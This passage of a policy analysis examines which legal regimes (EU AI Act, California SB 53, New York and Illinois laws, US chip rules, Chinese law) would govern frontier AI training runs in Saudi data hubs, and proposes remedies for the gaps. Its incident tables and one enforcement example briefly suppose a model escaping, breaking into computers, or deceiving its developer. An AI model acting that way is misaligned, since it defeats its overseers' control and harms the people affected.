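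If the talks fail, the Commission can start proceedings against the company under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, which allows a fine for intentionally or negligently failing to provide access for an evaluation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company would argue that it could not overrule a foreign government. The Commission would answer that the company chose where to keep the weights and should have secured a right of access before selling the model in Europe. The Commission's argument seems better, although a court might reduce the fine if Singapore had changed its position after the sale.

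The Commission could fine a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million and collect the fine from assets in the EU. If Singapore's government were the provider, the fine might be impossible to collect, because the EU treaties make the Commission's fines enforceable only against "persons other than States".

The Commission could also try to remove the model from the market without an evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but restricting or withdrawing a model need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could argue that a withdrawal meets this standard when the provider of a possibly dangerous model has blocked its evaluation.

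In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the European Commission keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if there is an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. The company might challenge such an order because the EU AI Act's articles on requests, measures and fines do not mention interim orders.

If the company then stops serving the bank in Paris, the Commission can still fine it for the earlier refusal. The time limit for a fine is five years from the end of the breach, and each new request for information restarts it, up to ten years in most cases. But the weights are still in Riyadh, and no official has examined them. The sanctions give a company with many European customers a strong reason to negotiate access, while a company with one French client might prefer to leave.

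### When one state forbids what another orders

A blocking law forbids people to give evidence to foreign authorities without their own government's permission. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, a strict example, bars organisations and individuals in China from giving foreign courts or law enforcement agencies data stored in China unless the Chinese authorities approve. Fines can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases, and the authorities can suspend the business.

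If a Hangzhou company offered a model in Europe and kept its test results in Hangzhou, it might need Beijing's permission to give them to the European Commission. The EU could fine the company for refusing, and China could fine it for complying without permission. Article 36 covers only data stored in China, so if the company trained the model in Riyadh and kept the logs there, the article would not, on its ordinary wording, apply to those logs, though rules on state secrets or technology exports might. Training abroad could therefore make some of a Chinese developer's records easier for foreign regulators to get.

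American courts do not treat a foreign blocking law as a complete defence. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), people injured when a French-built aircraft crashed in Iowa sued its makers. The makers argued that a French law barred them from producing documents and that the plaintiffs should first use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty for obtaining evidence abroad. The Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that the French law did not remove an American court's power to order production.

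The U.S. Supreme Court has asked judges to consider comity, or respect for another country's laws and interests. Judges weigh how important the documents are, how specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether there is another way to get it, and how much each country's interests would suffer. In *Richmark v. Timber Falling Consultants* (1992), the federal appeals court covering California upheld a fine of $10,000 a day against a Chinese company that cited China's secrecy laws to withhold information.

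Suppose an Extended Hub held the logs of a cyberattack by the San Francisco company's model, and the FTC wanted them but Singaporean law forbade their release. A request for those logs alone would be much more likely to succeed than a demand for every record in Riyadh. The company's best argument would be that it could provide the same information through testimony or copies in California. If the hub held the only detailed record, a court would probably order the company to hand it over, especially if the company had chosen the hub partly for its secrecy.

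In a Private Hub, the logs might be the Singaporean government's own documents. A judge would be more reluctant to punish a contractor for refusing to take documents from a foreign state, and might instead accept testimony about what the contractor's staff saw.

### Asking the other government for help

When no company within a government's reach controls the evidence, the government can ask another state to obtain it. Under mutual legal assistance, prosecutors send a request through their justice ministry, and officials in the other country collect the evidence under their own law. This process respects the other state's territory but is slow. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took an average of about ten months to answer such requests. In that time, the Riyadh cluster could complete nine training runs at the 10^26 threshold.

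Mutual legal assistance is mainly for criminal cases. In California, a company that fails to publish a safety framework faces a civil penalty, so prosecutors could not normally use mutual legal assistance to investigate it. They would have stronger grounds for a request if an escaped model broke into a computer system, because most countries punish unauthorised access to computers. The United States and Saudi Arabia do not appear to have a general mutual assistance treaty, so American prosecutors would have to rely on Saudi goodwill or a specialised convention.

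Evidence can disappear while a request is pending. An operator that deletes access logs after 90 days would have deleted the requested logs by the tenth month, unless someone had ordered it to keep them. Saudi officials could not collect the logs from a Private Hub even if they wanted to help. The request would have to go to the guest government, which may own the model under investigation.

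## Five training runs tested against every regime

The five cases below keep the computing the same and change the company, to show where these rules overlap and where they leave gaps. In each case, a developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations on 35,000 licensed GB300 chips outside Riyadh, which takes about 66 days. Every run starts on 1 March 2027, passes 10^25 operations on 4 March and 10^26 in early April, and finishes in the first week of May.

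The cases assume that Saudi Arabia has enacted the hub law as drafted and that no other law has changed since December 2026. The New York and Illinois statutes will be in force by March 2027, but Illinois will not require a safety framework or an audit until 2028.

### A Californian developer that releases its model worldwide

A large Californian developer trains its model in an Extended Hub under US law and releases it on 1 July. Choosing US law adds almost no duties, because Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute and state law would apply in the hub only if the agreement named a state. The company's duties come from its own status and its customers.

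SB 53 applies from 1 March because the company intends to pass 10^26 operations, and California's attorney general can sue it in its home state. Illinois's duties may not start until April, when the model passes that threshold. Illinois has a firmer basis for imposing them once the company has customers in Chicago.

New York's start date depends on how one reads the RAISE Act's scope. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the Act as applying to developers who make their models available in the state, which would make the start date 1 July. But the scope clause also covers models developed or operated partly in New York. If some of the training team works in Manhattan, the Act should apply from 1 March, and the company needs a disclosure statement on file by then.

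The European Commission's authority is certain from 1 July, but the company has to prepare for it earlier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories of the EU's code of practice must carry out a full risk-management process before major deployment decisions, such as a release in the EU. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) notes that the code also recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release. For a launch on 1 July, testing would need to start by about 3 June. It is doubtful whether the AI Act binds the company in March and April, while the model is still in training.

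If people in mainland China can use the model, the company must also file it with the CAC, China's internet regulator. The CAC would probably block an American service that had not filed.

### The same developer's subsidiary, with no release

Now suppose the company's Singaporean subsidiary conducts the run in the same hub, and nobody outside the corporate group ever uses the model.

SB 53 still treats the subsidiary as a large developer from 1 March, and probably the parent too if it ordered the run. The parent's involvement makes the law much easier to enforce, because California's courts have authority over the parent but perhaps not over a Singaporean company with no business in the state. If the subsidiary really planned and ran the training alone, the attorney general would have a weaker case.

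SB 53 is less clear about the parent's use of the model, because its definition of deployment leaves open whether a parent company is a third party. If it is, the subsidiary would have to publish a transparency report as soon as engineers in San Francisco logged in. The more natural reading is that a third party is someone outside the group, since the statute combines the revenue of affiliated companies. California would then receive only confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

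It might also hear less from employees. Kodama and Chen describe SB 53's special whistleblower protections as covering safety staff based in California. A safety engineer who works for the subsidiary in Riyadh may know the most about a problem and have no protection for reporting it.

Most of the other questions depend on where the model's users are. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the RAISE Act as not covering a model that nobody offers in New York. That reading fits poorly with the Act's requirement to report on internal use, so the Act probably covers the model if an analyst in Manhattan uses it. Use by engineers in Paris might similarly bring the model under the EU AI Act, but that is more doubtful. If all the users work in California, neither law is likely to apply.

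### A Chinese-owned company that serves only China

A Singaporean company with a parent in Hangzhou rents the chips in a Virtual Hub to train a model for a chatbot that it will offer only in mainland China. Singapore's law governs the content in the hub, but Singapore does not appear to have a binding rule on frontier training.

The United States can act earliest. The cluster is more than a hundred times the size at which the November 2026 chip rule applies to Chinese-owned customers, so the operator needs a licence to supply this customer. The grace period for existing arrangements ends on 17 February, 12 days before the run starts. BIS, the US export control agency, would probably refuse the licence.

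If the operator went ahead anyway, BIS could punish it but could not switch off the machines, and the run would be over in 66 days.

China's Interim Measures apply when the chatbot opens to the public. China's rules on data and technology exports may apply before 1 March if the parent sends training data or code to Riyadh. Running the chatbot from Riyadh would send users' messages out of China, so the company would more likely copy the finished weights to servers in China.

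The Chinese authorities can enforce all of this against the parent in Hangzhou. But the filing mainly concerns illegal or harmful content, so it would not necessarily show whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

### A Saudi developer outside any hub

A Saudi company trains its model in an ordinary data centre near Riyadh and uses it only for its own work. It has no staff or customers in the EU, China or the United States.

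Saudi law applies in full because no hub agreement displaces it. But the relevant rules are general ones on data, cloud computing and cybersecurity, plus non-binding AI guidance.

The other rule that clearly applies is the chip licence, which has bound the recipient since the chips arrived. BIS can enforce it by refusing to approve more chip exports, but no published licence term requires safety tests.

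SB 53's literal wording covers this company too, but a court would almost certainly not apply the law to a company with no connection to California.

### A new company that sells only outputs

The last developer was incorporated in 2026 in a country with no AI law, which Saudi Arabia has approved as a designated state for Virtual Hubs. It has investors but no revenue. After training its model in a Virtual Hub, it sells reports written by the model to clients in Milan and San Francisco, who never have access to the model itself.

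No frontier rule clearly applies during the run. Saudi Arabia could act if it thought hosting the content might harm another state. Pinsent Masons says this power also covers "interference in the internal affairs of another state", which might apply to a company selling election propaganda but is unlikely to apply to one selling market research.

The Commission's view is that the EU AI Act applies from the first sale in Milan, though a court might disagree. Even if the Commission is right, it would have to enforce the Act against a company with no office or assets in Europe. It could order the company to withdraw the model from the EU market, but the model was never available there.

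SB 53 also requires little of this company. The company had no revenue in the previous year, so it is not a large developer and does not owe a safety framework. It owes no transparency report because selling reports does not count as deploying a model. It might have to report a critical safety incident because it has clients in San Francisco. But the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, notes that the attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers.

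If the company earned more than $500 million in 2027, it would become a large developer on 1 January 2028, almost eight months after the run ended.

### The results

The dates in the table show when each regime would start to apply. "In practice" means the statute has no territorial limit, but a court would be very unlikely to apply it.

| Regime and trigger | Who could enforce it | Californian developer | Its subsidiary | Chinese-owned company | Saudi developer | New company |
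|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law admitted to the hub (location) | Guest or designated state | No frontier rule | No frontier rule | No frontier rule | Not in a hub | No frontier rule |
| Saudi law (location) | Saudi authorities | No frontier rule | No frontier rule | Only the power to act against harm | No frontier rule | Only the power to act against harm |
| EU AI Act (market entry) | European Commission | 1 July; doubtful from 1 March | Doubtful, from first use in the EU | No | No | Doubtful, from first sale in the EU |
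| China's Interim Measures (service to the public) | CAC | 1 July, if open to the mainland public | No | Launch in China | No | No |
| China's export rules (data or technology leaving China) | CAC and commerce ministry | No | No | Doubtful, before 1 March | No | No |
| California's SB 53 (developer's status) | State attorney general | 1 March | 1 March; doubtful if the subsidiary acts alone | No, in practice | No, in practice | Doubtful, incident reports only |
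| New York's RAISE Act (developer's status and a link to New York) | State attorney general and financial regulator | 1 March if developed partly in New York, otherwise 1 July | Doubtful, from first work or use in New York | No | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 (developer's status) | State attorney general and emergency agency | 1 July; doubtful from April | Doubtful, from April | No, in practice | No, in practice | No, in practice |
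| US federal reporting duty | Nobody | None in force | None in force | None in force | None in force | None in force |
| US chip rules (origin of the chips) | BIS | Before 1 March, for the operator | Before 1 March, for the operator | Before 1 March; BIS would probably refuse | Before 1 March | Before 1 March, for the operator |

The Californian developer comes under at least five regimes, including the chip rules. The Saudi developer trains a model of the same size on the same chips, but the chip licence is the only rule written with advanced AI in mind that clearly applies to it.

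### Duplicate documents and different deadlines

Most of the duplication affects the Californian developer. CSIS finds that four measures, including a safety framework, recur in American and international rules. New York expects more detail than California, according to Kodama and Chen, so a company that writes its framework to New York's standard can probably use it in all three states.

The three states also accept a transparency report that forms part of a longer document, such as the system card that many developers publish with a new model. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable.

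These documents are harder to reuse in Europe. Freshfields describes the AI Act as more prescriptive than SB 53 and focused on submissions to regulators. The company would probably need a public version for the states and a longer confidential one for the Commission.

The requirements for reporting internal use are nearly the same in the three states. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says New York's requirement matches California's. But a company needs New York's agreement to use any schedule other than quarterly, whereas in California it can choose one and notify the state. A company that switched to six-monthly summaries in California might still have to send New York one every quarter.

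This seems manageable for a large company. OpenAI even endorsed the Illinois bill, according to Crowell & Moring.

Incident reports are harder because the company has to prepare them quickly and the laws define incidents differently. The table shows the deadlines for three incidents after the model's release.

| Incident | EU code of practice | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
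| Thieves copy the weights, but nobody is hurt | 5 days | No report | No report |
| The model seriously disrupts a power grid, but nobody is hurt | 2 days | Only if the harm is catastrophic or the model deceived its developer | Same as California |
| The developer loses control of the model and someone dies | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |

California's 24-hour rule for imminent risks of death or serious injury has equivalents in New York and Illinois.

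The IAPP finds the AI Act's definition of a serious incident much broader than California's because it includes environmental damage and violations of fundamental rights. That comparison covers high-risk AI systems, but the EU code sets a 15-day deadline for reporting similar harms from general-purpose models.

The deadlines also start at different times. California's 15 days begin when the company discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Under the EU code, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the 15 days begin when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement. If the evidence is in the operator's logs in Riyadh, the American deadlines could pass before the company knows whether its model was responsible.

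A sensible company would prepare one factual report within 72 hours and adapt it for each regulator. The EU would also require later reports. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories must send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

### Does one regime accept another's paperwork?

SB 53 has a narrow recognition clause. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require reports to California.

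A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the office. It then complies with California's incident-reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and breaching the federal standard also violates SB 53. It must still publish its framework and transparency reports and send California its summaries on internal use.

New York has a similar clause but requires developers to send the state copies of their federal incident reports when they file them. Illinois's clause is broader because a developer that meets a qualifying federal standard can satisfy the whole Illinois Act, not just its rules on incidents. Wilson Sonsini explains that, to qualify, the federal standard must also match the state's requirements on catastrophic-risk assessment and independent audits.

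The three states do not yet seem to have a federal standard they could designate. President Trump's June 2026 order sets up voluntary testing before release, which is not an incident-reporting rule.

None of these clauses covers documents that a company prepared for another state or for the EU. New York and Illinois also state that their duties apply in addition to those under other laws. A company can send the same text to several regulators, but one regulator's acceptance does not bind the others.

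The EU does not accept compliance with SB 53 as compliance with the AI Act. A company that has not signed the code of practice must show the Commission that its own measures are adequate. The Commission suggests comparing them with the code and explaining any gaps. A framework written for California could serve as evidence, but the Commission would judge it by European standards.

The chip rules also do not replace the frontier AI rules. A licence from BIS shows that the operator may have the chips, but not that the developer has met its duties under California or EU law.

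### Three kinds of gap

No frontier rule applies to the Saudi developer while it keeps the model in-house. None applies to the new company during training either, except possibly a duty to report incidents in California. Neither company is avoiding a rule, because no government with clear authority over these runs has written one that requires the developer to look for dangerous capabilities.

In other cases, a rule applies only after training begins. The Chinese-owned company must file its model before the chatbot opens, but it could train the model and use it internally for a year before filing. The EU AI Act clearly covers the Californian developer from 1 July, 122 days after the run began. California's law fills much of that gap for this company, but a French developer training in the same hub might have no American duties, leaving only the EU's uncertain rules for the training period.

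A rule that applies only after training can still influence training if the developer knows it will apply. A company planning to sell in Europe has a good reason to keep records and test its model from the start. The gap is more serious when the developer has not decided whether to release the model, or has decided not to.

In the last kind of gap, a rule applies but no government can effectively enforce it. If the Commission is right about outputs, the new company has duties under the AI Act from its first sale in Milan. But the Commission may have no assets to seize and no model to remove from the market. California may be entitled to an incident report from the company but has no specific penalty to impose if it never receives one.

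The Chinese-owned company's chips are a less extreme example. BIS can punish the operator, so the rule has some force, but the punishment may come after the company has copied the weights to China. Small penalties can also weaken a rule. Under Illinois's SB 315, a company that fails to file its disclosure statement can owe $1,000 a day, while the Riyadh cluster costs about $2.5 million a day to rent.

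These gaps need different solutions. A new statute could help with the Saudi developer, but another duty on the new company would achieve little if nobody could enforce it.

### Which remedies would help?

Four changes could close some of these gaps.

| Remedy | Runs it could cover | Gap it would mainly address |
|---|---|---|
| A duty triggered by training | All five, if Saudi Arabia adopted it and applied it inside hubs | No rule, or a late rule |
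| Rules that look through subsidiaries to the parent | The subsidiary's run, and the Chinese-owned company's if China adopted them | No rule, or weak enforcement |
| Safety terms in chip licences | All five, while developers need US chips | No rule, or weak enforcement |
| Frontier duties in hub agreements | The two runs in an Extended Hub | No rule, or a late rule |

A state could require anyone starting a training run above 10^26 operations to notify a regulator and assess the risks, whatever they planned to do with the model. Only Saudi Arabia could impose this duty on all five developers on the basis of where they train. It would need to state that the duty applies in hubs, since the draft law would otherwise displace it. An American version would cover the Californian developer and perhaps its subsidiary, but SB 53 already requires much of this.

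The main objection is that Saudi Arabia has little reason to adopt such a duty, because it wants to attract developers and they could move to Abu Dhabi or Malaysia. DGA Group reports that the Saudi Council of Ministers designated 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence" as part of a drive to become a global AI hub. The objection is strong against a licensing system but weaker against a short confidential notice, since a developer spending about $165 million on computing is unlikely to change countries to avoid submitting one.

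US experience also supports starting modestly. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while those closer to existing industry practice became law.

A legislature could make a parent company responsible for any frontier model trained by a company it controls, wherever the training takes place. SB 53 already combines the revenue of affiliated companies, and US chip rules depend partly on where a customer's ultimate parent is based. Parent liability would be fairly easy to enforce because the parent usually has the relevant information and has assets at home.

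The main objection is that companies could use contracts instead of ownership. Suppose the Californian developer owned 20% of the new company, paid for its training run in advance and bought everything the model produced. It would get most of the benefits of a subsidiary without formally controlling the company. A rule could cover anyone who pays for or directs a run, but if worded too broadly, it would also cover ordinary investors and customers.

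Looking through to a parent also can't cover a developer that has no parent, so a spending test would work better for the new company. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review its definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, including whether "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced" companies. A company that can pay for this run is well resourced even if it has no sales, so the department would have good grounds to recommend a spending test.

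BIS could cover all five runs by adding safety reporting and testing terms to its chip licences, without waiting for Saudi legislation. Operators can adapt to such terms. Morgan Lewis reports that some Emirati companies have already developed compliance frameworks to meet earlier US requirements on security and diversion.

A requirement to test a model "before release" would never take effect for the subsidiary, the Saudi developer or the new company. The terms should therefore also require testing before a developer relies on a model internally or sells its outputs.

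The main objection is that safety would then depend on American foreign policy. Other countries could reasonably object to the US Commerce Department supervising training worldwide.

In a hub agreement, Saudi Arabia and the guest state could require developers to report large runs, assess their models and let evaluators test them inside the hub. Disputes about jurisdiction would be less likely because both governments would have consented. The Tony Blair Institute argues that hosting exposes the host state to political, legal and security risks and requires safeguards, so Saudi Arabia has some interest of its own in knowing about a dangerous run.

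A template for these agreements already exists. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026) describes a framework that the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published in May. The framework covers where data stays, who has access, audits, encryption and how a guest can leave. None of these topics is specific to frontier training, but governments could add the duties to the provisions on access and audits. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) calls the framework a "blueprint", so a standard clause in it could spread to many agreements.

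If the United States were the guest state, the agreement might reduce duplication. California could perhaps designate the agreement's incident-reporting rules under SB 53, if they were strict enough and the agreement counted as federal law.

The main objection is that developers could choose a hub whose guest state required less. The agreements would also not cover Virtual Hubs or ordinary data centres. Saudi Arabia could fix the first problem by setting the same minimum conditions for every guest state and Virtual Hub provider, but the Saudi developer would still need a separate rule.

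A reporting term in chip licences is probably the most practical first step, because BIS could introduce it quickly and it could cover every run described here. It would work better if Saudi Arabia then adopted the same requirement for all large data centres, inside and outside hubs. The duty would no longer depend on US chip policy, and a developer could not avoid it by changing hub type or country of incorporation.
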